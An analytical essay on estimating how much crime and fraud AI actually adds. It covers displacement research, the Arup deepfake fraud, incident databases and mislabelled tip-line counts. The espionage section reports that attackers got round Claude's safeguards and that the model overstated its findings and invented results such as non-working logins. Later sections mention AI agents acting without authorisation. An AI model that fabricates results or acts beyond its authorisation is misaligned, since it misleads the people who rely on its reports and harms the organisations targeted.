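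Several of Guerette's examples fit this account. Sweden's new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and there was no evidence that fraudsters had moved to the other crimes researchers thought likely. Cash machine crime fell in New York and Los Angeles after security improved in the early 1990s, without a matching increase in bank robbery. Hesseling's review of the early research, *Displacement*, describes offenders as most likely to move when they already know the new targets or when the new crime has similar choice-structuring properties to the old one.

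### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the largest review of the question, examined 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 observations, each a test of whether crime had moved in some way. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them, and its opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27 per cent. Diffusion means that crime also falls in places or among targets that the measure did not cover, for instance because burglars don't know exactly which streets have the new patrols. Guerette's guide gives the results for 572 of the observations by type.

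| Type of displacement | What offenders change | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Type of victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26 per cent is the share of tests in which researchers saw some displacement, not the share of crimes that moved, so it doesn't show that a quarter of AI frauds are substitution and three quarters are new. Tactical displacement, the type closest to swapping an old tool for AI, is one of the least studied, with only 49 tests, 11 of which found it.

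The counts have other weaknesses. Reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and many of the evaluations had designs too weak to show whether displacement had occurred. Most follow-up periods lasted less than two years. Guerette also warns that offenders may move to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, so the research may undercount the kind of displacement that matters here. Hesseling cites several authors who doubted that anyone could measure the full extent of displacement, because offenders can change several things at once.

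In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could weigh spatial displacement against the gains from the measure. When crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area. To make this comparison, analysts often use the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (2003). They compare three areas: the response area (R), which receives the measure, a neighbouring area (D) to which crime might move, and a control area (C) that the measure should not affect. With b for the number of crimes before and a for the number after, the quotient is

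WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

The quotient divides the change in the neighbouring area by the change in the response area, both measured relative to the control. If the measure worked, the change in the response area is negative, so a positive quotient means crime also fell next door, which is diffusion. A value above 1 means it fell by more there than in the response area. A value between 0 and −1 means some crime moved but the measure still reduced the total. At −1 the displaced crime cancels the gain, and below −1 it exceeds the gain. The quotient is unreliable if the measure barely worked, because dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result.

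Guerette applies the formula to a project in a poor neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crimes there fell from 207 to 110, while crimes in the surrounding area fell from 178 to 157 and crimes in the control area rose from 308 to 318. The guide gives a quotient of 0.411, but its figures produce 0.26. If crime would otherwise have followed the control area's trend, the project prevented about 104 crimes in the neighbourhood and 27 in the surrounding area, or roughly one in the surrounding area for every four in the neighbourhood.

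The same arithmetic works for the invented country at the start of this section. It had 600 AI frauds, where there would have been none without AI, and 500 fewer other frauds than the 1,100 expected. Dividing −500 by 600 gives −0.83, so 83 per cent of the AI frauds replaced other frauds, and the remaining 17 per cent, or 100 frauds, were additional.

Later research on police patrols and crackdowns found much the same as the work on locks and cameras. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies and pooled the results of 16. On average, crime and disorder fell significantly in the target areas, and any increases nearby were insignificant. The benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there. This is good evidence that crime does not simply move to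 the next area, but we can infer little from it about whether a fraudster would go back to email if voice cloning disappeared.

### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

Britain's switch to chip-and-PIN cards is a closer parallel, because it took away a tool of fraud. Criminals used to copy a payment card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. From 2004 to 2006, British banks and shops moved to cards with a chip, which is much harder to copy, and customers typed a PIN instead of signing. In *Chip-and-PIN*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, King (2012) reports that losses from counterfeit cards fell by 63 per cent between 2004 and 2010, and losses from lost or stolen cards by 61 per cent. Over the same period, fraud on purchases made without the physical card, mostly online or by phone, rose from 30 to 62 per cent of card fraud.

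The share of online and phone fraud would have risen even if no fraudsters had moved online, because other fraud shrank. The amounts lost are more informative. King's percentages imply total losses of about £500 million in 2004. For 2008, the trade magazine Electronic Payments International gives £328.4 million of card-not-present fraud, 54 per cent of the total. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) gives figures for 2010 and 2017.

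| Year | Fraud without the physical card | All other card fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £150m | £350m | £500m |
| 2008 | £330m | £280m | £610m |
| 2010 | £230m | £140m | £370m |
| 2017 | £410m | £160m | £570m |

The answer depends heavily on which year is compared with 2004. By 2008, fraud without the card had grown by about £180 million and other card fraud had fallen by only £70 million, so the chips could have seemed to make matters worse. By 2010, the increase since 2004 was £80 million and the decrease was £210 million, which looks like modest displacement and a large net reduction in fraud. By 2017, the increase exceeded the decrease again.

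People were spending far more on cards, and far more online, than in 2004. Comparing the raw totals ignores this growth, because it assumes that card fraud would have stayed at its 2004 level without chips. King's 2019 paper gives two reasons for the increase in fraud on purchases made without the physical card: fraudsters shifted their attention to these purchases, and the number of them was growing rapidly anyway. As a share of spending, card fraud fell from 0.14 per cent in 2004 to 0.12 per cent in 2008 and 0.07 per cent in 2017. At the 2004 rate, losses in 2017 would have been about £1.1 billion, roughly twice the actual figure.

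That is a poor counterfactual too, because other things improved. King credits the fall in online fraud after 2008 mainly to a separate password check for online purchases. Some fraud also moved abroad. The new cards still had a magnetic stripe, so criminals copied it and used the counterfeits in countries without chip terminals. Losses to counterfeit cards rose in 2007 and 2008 before falling again. This probably explains why *Strategies of Adaptation and Diversification* (Finch 2011), which draws on interviews with fraudsters before and after the change, describes a dramatic increase in counterfeit fraud, while King counts a large fall. In Australia, shops got chip terminals years before all cash machines did, and counterfeit fraud continued at the machines until 2016.

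The industry body UK Finance says chip-and-PIN "worked", citing a 95 per cent reduction in counterfeit card losses over 20 years. That is a fair claim about counterfeit cards, but the figure does not show how much card fraud there would have been without chips. In the first half of 2025, criminals still stole £215 million through remote purchases, often by tricking customers into giving away their one-time passcodes.

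In 2008, it was hard to tell whether chip cards had driven the rise in online fraud, because offenders had changed their methods while online shopping was also growing. Claims that AI drove a rise in impersonation fraud raise the same problem. An analyst has to estimate how much fraud the growth in online shopping, instant payments or social media would have produced by itself before attributing the rest to offenders' new methods.

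### Cars that are harder to steal

Researchers have dealt with displacement more convincingly in studying the engine immobiliser, an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its own key. The European Union made it compulsory in all new cars, so whether a car had one depended largely on when it was built, not on how worried its owner was about theft. The economists van Ours and Vollaard used this to estimate the device's effect on car theft in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008.

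Comparing cars with and without an anti-theft device can overstate how many thefts it prevents, because thieves may turn to unprotected cars. Suppose thieves take 100 new cars and 100 old ones a year, and then a rule requires the device in new cars. Thefts of new cars fall to 40 a year, but thefts of old cars rise to 120. New cars now suffer a third as many thefts as old ones, which suggests that the device prevents two thefts in three, but total thefts have fallen by only 20 per cent, from 200 to 160.

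Van Ours and Vollaard allowed for this shift. Their working paper put the overall reduction in car theft at 50 per cent, and the published version, *The engine immobiliser*, put it at 40 per cent. It also estimated that preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros. *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (Kriven and Ziersch, 2007) found fewer thefts of new cars and evidence of a shift towards older models without the device. Displacement occurred in both countries, but in the Netherlands it was clearly partial. Many thieves evidently wanted a car that was easy to steal and did not want to learn a harder method.

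### National totals and the severity of each case

Criminologists also cite Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew's study of suicides in England and Wales during the years when the gas industry made household gas far less poisonous. The annual number fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries. If people would always have found another way, the national total should hardly have changed. Other things also changed in those years, and a total cannot show why any one person lived, but the comparison with the rest of Europe makes a general improvement an unlikely explanation.

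Removing a tool can also change how serious each case is without changing the number of cases. The criminologist Franklin Zimring studied attacks in Chicago and reported in 1968 that gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks. Opponents of gun control in the United States have often said that people who mean to kill will use a knife if they have no gun, but Zimring argued that many attackers had no settled intention to kill, so their choice of weapon affected whether the victim died. If the attackers had all used knives, Chicago might have had just as many attacks but far fewer deaths.

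Gun attacks might kill more often because the people most determined to kill choose guns. Zimring tested this in 1972 by comparing attacks with guns of different calibres. Larger-calibre guns killed about twice as often as small ones, and few attackers choose a calibre according to how badly they want to kill, which suggests that the weapon itself affects the number of deaths. The economist Philip Cook compared robbery in 50 American cities and found a related pattern. In cities where more people owned guns, robbers used guns more often and more victims died, but robbery overall was no more common.

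A similar argument may apply to fraud. If AI helps a fraudster keep up a convincing conversation for weeks, the number of frauds could stay the same while the average victim loses more, as in the 500 substituted frauds above. The same objection applies, since the most skilled and ambitious gangs may be the first to use AI and would have stolen more with any tool. An analyst could use Zimring's solution and compare victims of the same gangs who were targeted with different versions of a tool for reasons unrelated to their wealth, such as the date of a software upgrade.

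### When an opportunity opens

Almost all of this research is about what happens when someone closes an opportunity for crime, whereas AI opens one, but some of the lessons apply to both. If making a crime harder reduces total crime, then the total isn't fixed, and making a crime easier should increase it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, a chapter of a manual for crime analysts, says that bank robbers don't need a fixed income from crime and "would commit more robberies if these became easy". Treating all AI frauds as substitution assumes that each fraudster would have stolen just as much without AI, and the displacement studies give good reason to doubt that.

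The idea of choice-structuring properties, the features of a crime that affect who chooses to commit it, also helps to predict where added frauds would come from. AI changes the skill and effort that some crimes take, so people who were once put off may start offending. Existing fraudsters may commit more frauds in the same working week, and some attempts that would have failed will succeed. If newcomers were responsible, there would be more first-time offenders among those arrested. If faster work were responsible, there would be more frauds per offender, and better deception would raise the success rate per attempt. If none of these has changed, AI has probably replaced an older tool, as it seems to do for hackers who now ask a chatbot for code they once copied from a forum.

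These percentages can't be applied directly to AI. The 26 per cent comes from tests of what happened after someone had made a crime harder or less rewarding. Nearly half of those tests looked only at whether crime moved to another place, and even the 49 tactical tests concern offenders who lost a method, whereas AI gives offenders a new one. The studies also follow people who were already committing the crime, so they leave out anyone who would have become a fraudster if fraud had been easier. That group may account for much of the harm AI adds.

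Guerette explains that displacement is limited partly because offenders often don't know how to commit another crime and would need time to learn. That limit may be weaker now, because a chatbot can shorten the learning time, translate a script or write a fake website. Offenders who lose one method may therefore find the next one sooner than the burglars and car thieves in the older studies did. If so, a forecast based on the modest displacement in those studies would underestimate how much occurs when a bank blocks a type of fraud.

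Removing AI would not necessarily undo the effects of introducing it. Suppose a country's fraudsters lost all their AI tools tomorrow. Fraud might not fall to the 1,100 cases it would have reached if the tools had never existed, because some newcomers would by then have learned how to commit fraud and made contacts for laundering the money. If fraud fell only from 1,200 cases to 1,150, an analyst who treated 1,150 as the counterfactual would attribute 50 frauds to AI and miss the other 50.

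## Single incidents and databases of incidents

Few people see an estimate of how much fraud there would have been without AI. They hear about single cases, and the best known is the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, in January 2024. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, then joined a video conference about confidential transactions. The chief financial officer on the call was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, and the employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

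### What AI did in the Arup fraud

The fullest official account, which does not name the firm, is the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024. Police believe the fraudsters made the video in advance from clips of the officer that anyone could download, so the employee never interacted with the person on the screen. The "officer" gave instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message.

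The fraud needed much more than a video. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the employee made 15 transfers within a week, and the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem credible. A police inspector said such fraudsters rely on urgency and on employees' reluctance to interrupt a superior. The fraudsters also needed five bank accounts to receive the money and a firm where such payments could continue for days. According to *Multi-million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses*, an article by the law firm Stewarts, the employee discovered the fraud only on contacting headquarters. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said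 the fraudsters had not compromised any of the firm's systems.

Fraudsters were stealing larger sums before deepfakes were known. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, posed as a hardware supplier and used forged invoices and emails to take more than US$120 million from Google and Facebook. FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, lost about €50 million around the start of 2016 to a "fake president" fraud, in which someone posing as the chief executive emails an employee to order a secret payment. Fraudsters also faked video calls before deepfakes were known. In 2015 and 2016, a group pretending to be the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, took more than €50 million from a few wealthy people, and on some video calls one fraudster wore a silicone mask of his face.

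AI is clearly not necessary for frauds of this kind and size, but it may have been necessary at Arup. Only the successful frauds became famous, and nobody knows how many firms ignored emails like the one that fooled FACC. Police told reporters that the Arup employee was suspicious of the first email but dropped those doubts after seeing apparent colleagues on the call. If so, the email alone would have failed with this employee, though a phone call from a good mimic might still have worked. The Standard reported that the fraudsters also invited other employees to the meeting, and one of them might have believed the email.

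The published accounts disagree on how much AI the fraudsters used. In Kong's South China Morning Post report, *Everyone looked real*, a police superintendent says that everyone on the call except the victim was fake. Stewarts mentions one deepfake among several participants, and the government's reply describes only the impersonated company officer. Building Design's *Cyber attack believed to have originated in Hong Kong* reports that Arup confirmed that fake voices and images were used but would not give details during the police investigation. Nobody has published the video, the messages or the firm's rules for approving payments.

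### Tracing a cause through one case

Social scientists who study a single war or election often use a method called process tracing, which also suits a single incident. The investigator sets out step by step how the supposed cause would have produced the outcome, and works out what evidence each step should have left. The investigator then does the same for the rival explanations and looks for evidence that would tell them all apart.

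An explanation must pass what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a "hoop" test to remain plausible, but passing proves little. If the video persuaded the Arup employee to pay, the first transfer must have come after the call. A transfer made the day before would show that the employee was willing to pay without the video. If there was no earlier transfer, the video still might not have mattered, because the forged email also came before the payments.

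Finding a "smoking gun", by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find one does not rule it out. An example would be a message the employee sent before the call refusing to pay, followed by one sent after it agreeing to pay. The employee's early doubts come close to this, but the evidence for them seems to be what the employee told police after the loss, when anyone would want to stress how convincing the fake was. Dated messages would be better evidence.

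A thorough trace of the Arup fraud could show that the company would not have lost the money if the fraudsters had used a forged email instead of the deepfake video. One such case is also enough to refute the claim that a deepfake cannot fool a finance department. But one case cannot give a rate, because it leaves out the calls that failed and the frauds that used older tools.

### One large case and a city's totals

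By the end of May 2024, the Hong Kong police had recorded three frauds involving deepfakes: a HK$200,000 loan fraud that they broke up in August 2023, the Arup case, and a loss of nearly HK$4 million at a trading company in May 2024. The government reported these cases in reply to a legislator who had cited a study that found a tenfold increase in such scams in the first quarter of that year. The study may have counted attempts that firms blocked. Three police cases are too few to show a trend.

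One large case can still distort a total. Lo (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that online fraud cases in Hong Kong rose by less than 1 per cent in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37 per cent, from HK$1.61 billion to HK$2.2 billion. A police insider partly attributed the higher losses to two deepfake scams. The Arup loss equals about a third of the increase, and without it losses would have risen by about 24 per cent. Even if Arup would have lost nothing without AI, something else accounted for most of the rise.

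The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* reports that deception cases of all kinds fell by 2.9 per cent in 2025, the year after the case, and that losses fell by 11.3 per cent. It was the first decline in cases since 2019. AI may still have contributed to fraud, since the police had also stepped up their efforts and losses might have fallen further without AI.

Old scams can also surge again, so a rise in impersonation by phone is not by itself a sign of AI. *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams* (Yau, 2026) reports a 46 per cent rise in phone scams, with 3,766 cases from January to May. The police operation dealt with 54 cases, mostly "guess who I am" scams, which worked long before voice cloning. In these, the caller lets victims name the friend or relative they think is calling, then pretends to be that person.

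### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions.

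People still had to choose the targets, build the system that directed the model and get round the model's safeguards. They relied mostly on freely available security software, and the targets had exploitable weaknesses. Anthropic added that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as login details that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its output, which the company described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

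Some outside researchers told the news site Ars Technica that they doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists press coverage of the case, including a headline with "autonomous" in quotation marks and the comment that the campaign "still required a ton of human work".

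The 80 to 90 per cent figure is AI's share of the work, not of the harm. AI may have done most of the work in attacks that people would otherwise have carried out themselves. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five times as many organisations, and at 90 per cent ten times as many. These are upper limits, which the group would reach only if labour was its sole constraint and nobody lost time checking results the AI had invented. Anthropic could see what the group did on its service, but probably not the hours that people spent elsewhere, so the true human share may be higher than 10 to 20 per cent.

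Some of the break-ins would very likely have succeeded with older methods, since state-backed groups have been getting into well-defended organisations for decades without AI. It is harder to say whether the group could have attacked 30 organisations in the same weeks with the same staff. An investigator would want to know how many targets the group handled before it used Claude, but Anthropic did not publish a figure. The case is good evidence that a model can do most of the work in a real intrusion, but much weaker evidence that anyone lost data they would otherwise have kept.

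### Cases from 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news reports of harm involving AI. Unlike the Arup and Anthropic cases, one entry from July 2026 allows a comparison between AI and an older method used by the same person. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who set a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to attack systems by itself. Those attacks failed at the login stage, while the hacker's manual attacks succeeded and led to stolen data. This suggests that AI added nothing to the theft, although the hacker may have used the manual attacks on easier targets. Yet the entry's summary wrongly credits the AI-driven attacks with enabling the theft.

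A breach of Mexican government agencies did far more damage. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), the attackers used Claude, and at times ChatGPT, to find weaknesses and write code, and stole 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data between December 2025 and January 2026. The entry refers to "hackers" in one place and "a hacker" in another. The number of attackers matters for judging AI's role, because one person who broke into several agencies within weeks probably depended on AI more than a team would have. The most useful evidence for process tracing would be the order of events, such as whether the attackers had tried and failed before they turned to the chatbots.

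Investigators sometimes infer the use of AI from traces in an attack's code. The OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) describes explanatory comments and other coding patterns typical of models. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Comments and patterns like these are decent evidence that a model helped to write the code, but a skilled person might have found the same flaw without AI. Google also stopped the attack, so there were no losses to attribute to AI.

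### What the lists count

Collecting many cases may not solve the problem of relying on one. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that lists cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did, had 289 entries on 17 November 2026: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he built the site to find out how much attackers really use AI. That newsletter, published on 18 November, put the total at 286, three fewer than the site listed the day before, so the count evidently changes between versions.

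The site grades each entry by the strength of its evidence, with 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. For 201 entries it found only one independent publisher, and for another 31 it relied entirely on other incident databases. The grades concern whether the attackers used AI, not whether the attack would have failed without it. Arup's loss of HK$200 million counts as one confirmed entry, and so does an unsuccessful attempt in 2024 to fool an employee of the password company LastPass with an imitation of its chief executive's voice.

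The home page of *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that its counts include only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

The OECD's monitor covers all harms from AI, not only cyberattacks. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which AI has led to harm "directly or indirectly". Events in which harm is plausible are classed as "AI hazards", and the OECD has included news about export controls on AI chips in this category. An AI system writes each entry's summary and the reasons for its classification. The monitor labels both as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to treat the content as the official views of the OECD.

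Causal wording tends to become stronger as a claim passes from its source into a database. INTERPOL announced that AI was "linked to" 55 per cent of cybercrime in Africa, and the OECD's entry is titled *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa*. The OECD's entry on the espionage campaign, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), states that the use of AI "directly led to realized harm". The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) describes a 70 per cent rise since 2023 in cyberattacks of every kind as "driven by attackers leveraging AI and automation". The reasons given for the African entry establish that criminals used AI and that victims suffered harm. They do not consider whether the harm would have occurred without AI, so the monitor can record a crime in which AI only replaced another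 method as an AI incident.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database and reviewed more than 750 of its entries, use a looser word, describing incidents as harm events in which AI systems are "implicated". Anyone can submit a case, and the database invites people who are in doubt to submit it anyway. Its list includes a hack of the dating-advice app Tea, because the app reportedly used AI to check users' identities and photographs. Its information security pages also include Chinese-linked hackers who reportedly used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems. AI was a tool of the attackers in the Taiwanese case and part of the victim's product in the Tea case. "Implicated" fits both cases, but it would be a mistake to count them together as attacks caused by AI.

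The lists also differ in what counts as one incident. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft jointly described five state-backed groups that had used OpenAI's models, and *AI Hacking Incidents* has an entry for each. The OECD's monitor, by contrast, recorded all of INTERPOL's findings on Africa as a single incident, and did the same with an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious use. Another of its single incidents, *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams*, covers US$893 million of losses in the United States and £1.28 billion of fraud in the United Kingdom. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a dataset from 2026, has 7,725 entries because it includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real events. Comparing the number of entries in two such lists, or in one list whose counting rules have changed, is therefore close to meaningless.

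### How a list can grow when attacks do not

A database can include a case only if someone notices it and chooses to publish it. The Hong Kong police said they were highlighting the Arup fraud because it involved a large sum and was the first of its kind in the city. They would be less likely to hold a press conference about a tenth such fraud involving a smaller amount.

Disclosures by AI companies can add many entries at once. For 2024, *AI Hacking Incidents* lists the five state-backed groups that OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed in February and three others that OpenAI described in an October report. Eight of the year's 27 entries come from these two publications. Without them, the list would have had 19 entries, though the number of attacks would have been the same. More AI companies now look for misuse and report it, which is welcome but raises the counts.

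New lists also give incidents more places to appear. In October 2026, Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) opened a live timeline of incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) covers similar events and notes that critics blame many of them on AI companies' security lapses. Some lists also reuse reports from others. MIT's *Incident View*, for example, shows reports from the AI Incident Database as sorted by an AI classifier. The same event may therefore appear in several lists, and readers may mistake this for independent confirmation.

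Other habits make the lists too short. In July 2026 the Hong Kong government said that the police keep no figures on AI in blackmail cases because AI is "merely one of the tools" for committing the offence. Of the city's 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026, those that involved AI will reach a list only if someone publicises them. Greig believes that frauds like Arup's happen more often than people realise, and many firms would rather keep quiet about them. Reports also come late. In Ortutay's timeline, researchers reported in September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. The counts for recent months will therefore probably rise.

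### The growing share of autonomous work

Publicity can easily increase the number of incidents in a database, but it is less likely to change the proportions of different kinds of incidents. *AI Hacking Incidents* records whether AI only assisted a person, did the attack work with some human direction, or did it alone.

| Year | Reports | AI did attack work | AI only assisted | Share in which AI did attack work |
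|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 67 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 98 | 45% |

If journalists and security firms had simply written up more cases of every kind, the share in the last column would have stayed about the same. But from 2025 to 2026, the number of reports in which AI only assisted rose by about half, while the number in which it did attack work increased sixfold. The press is also unlikely to have missed many autonomous attacks in 2024, because the first one would have been a much bigger story then than another is now.

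But reporting habits may have changed. By 2026 a criminal using a chatbot to polish an email was hardly news, so firms may have stopped reporting such cases, which would raise the share of autonomous attacks. For the 79 autonomous cases to be only 16 per cent of the total, as in 2025, there would have to be about 407 cases in which AI only assisted, and the site has 98. Firms would have had to leave out three out of four assisted cases that they would have reported a year earlier. That seems too many for changed reporting to be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it.

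Changes in wording could also matter. After Anthropic's report, security firms had a reason to call something "autonomous" that they might once have called automation, and the site can only go by what its sources wrote.

Anthropic's records help somewhat because they do not depend on news coverage. Among the 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic rated 33 per cent of users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. Users also shifted from using AI to break into systems towards using it once inside. Anthropic's detection methods may have changed over the year, and it used its own scoring system. It wrote only that the evidence was "consistent with" AI helping to make attackers more dangerous, but the OECD's corresponding entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), says that the shift "disrupted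 critical infrastructure, and contributed to major hacks".

Both sources support the claim that attackers have given AI more of the work, and the models' improvement in controlled tests makes it more believable. Neither gives a figure for attacks without AI, so they cannot show what share of cybercrime relies on AI in this way. A report by the security firm Malwarebytes, quoted by TechCentral.ie, found that intrusions run by a person at a keyboard "still dominated" in 2025, the year of the first confirmed attacks orchestrated by AI. Some of the 79 cases in 2026 may have replaced attacks run by people, and others may have failed, as the DeepSeek attacks did.

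## Counts and surveys that label harms as AI-related

A list of incidents contains only publicised cases, so it can't show what share of all crimes involved AI. Complaint centres and surveys seem better placed to measure that share, because they cover thousands of cases and can divide by a total. They have produced some of the most quoted figures on AI and crime, including 485,000 reports of AI-related child abuse material, US$893 million of AI-related fraud in the United States, and the use of AI in 84 per cent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. To judge such a figure, a reader needs to know who decided which cases involved AI, what rule they used, and how many cases they considered in total. Knowing this makes it much easier to check any causal claim based on the figure.

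### A checkbox on the child-abuse tip line

Technology companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. The reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in all of 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times published the new figure in July 2025 under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how other news reports and a press release for a Senate bill repeated this interpretation until Bloomberg looked into the figure in January 2026.

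Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. It had been scanning the training data for its AI models and automatically comparing the files with a database of known images of real victims. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78 per cent of the reports behind the headline contained no AI-generated images. Many of Amazon's reports may not have contained abuse images at all, because the company had deliberately set a loose standard for a match to avoid missing anything, which produced a high proportion of false matches.

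The rule for ticking the box was ambiguous. Under NCMEC's technical instructions, the box was for files believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for known images in training data, for text prompts asking an AI tool for such images, and for users' attempts to upload known images to an AI tool. In February 2025, five months before the headline, NCMEC had told Pfefferkorn's research team that companies meant different things by it. After Bloomberg's report, NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was modernising its systems to allow clearer reporting, but that companies choose what to enter and Amazon had not included the files concerned.

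Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. AI caused this rise in the sense that Amazon would have had no reason to scan these files if it had not been training AI models. But the images already existed, so the rise is a detection effect, a change in recorded harm that comes from more searching, reporting or labelling rather than from more harm.

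The same tip line provides an example unrelated to AI. Online platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a US law called the REPORT Act expanded what they had to report. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes the new number as a more realistic reflection of how many children are trafficked online. That is plausible, but it also means that the earlier count missed many cases, so the twelvefold rise is very poor evidence that trafficking increased.

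NCMEC eventually counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for the whole of 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks them down.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no usable details | 1,100,000 | 73% |
| Users working on or altering an abuse file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 10% |
| An AI link, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 | 9% |
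| Users trying to generate material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 2% |
| Material that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 0.2% |

NCMEC gives most of these numbers as minimums, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million. The sixth row contains one in 200 of the reports, but would contain most of them if the original headline were literally true.

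Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC still received about 400,000, roughly six times the total for 2024. At least 182,000 of the year's reports concern people who used AI tools on abuse images or tried to make new ones, so the problem was not imaginary. Pfefferkorn wrote in January, before NCMEC published this breakdown, that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That was a reasonable conclusion, because NCMEC had told Bloomberg that everyone except Amazon had sent "really, really small volumes". Part of the growth probably comes from AI companies' efforts to catch people who misuse their tools, since OpenAI alone sent 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Companies also report attempts that they block, which may never result in an image. It is therefore unknown how much of the sixfold rise is new abuse, though it would be surprising if none of it were.

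Companies that report to NCMEC's tip line also fail to mark most of the AI-generated images they send, even though they ticked the AI box on hundreds of thousands of reports that contained none. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies had marked just over 11,000, or one for every 14 that the staff identified.

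### The FBI's count of complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where people report online fraud, counted 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of US$893 million. These made up 2.2 per cent of the 1,008,597 complaints it received and 4.3 per cent of the US$20.9 billion in total losses.

The FBI found these cases through the complainants' own words and through keywords, so in effect the victims applied the label. This method can miss frauds that used AI and count frauds that didn't. A victim who never suspected that a voice was cloned will not mention AI, while one who put money into a fake platform that promised profits from "AI trading" may well mention it, even if the fraudsters built the platform without AI. INTERPOL describes two fake platforms in Africa that made this promise, though their promoters also used deepfake videos of national leaders.

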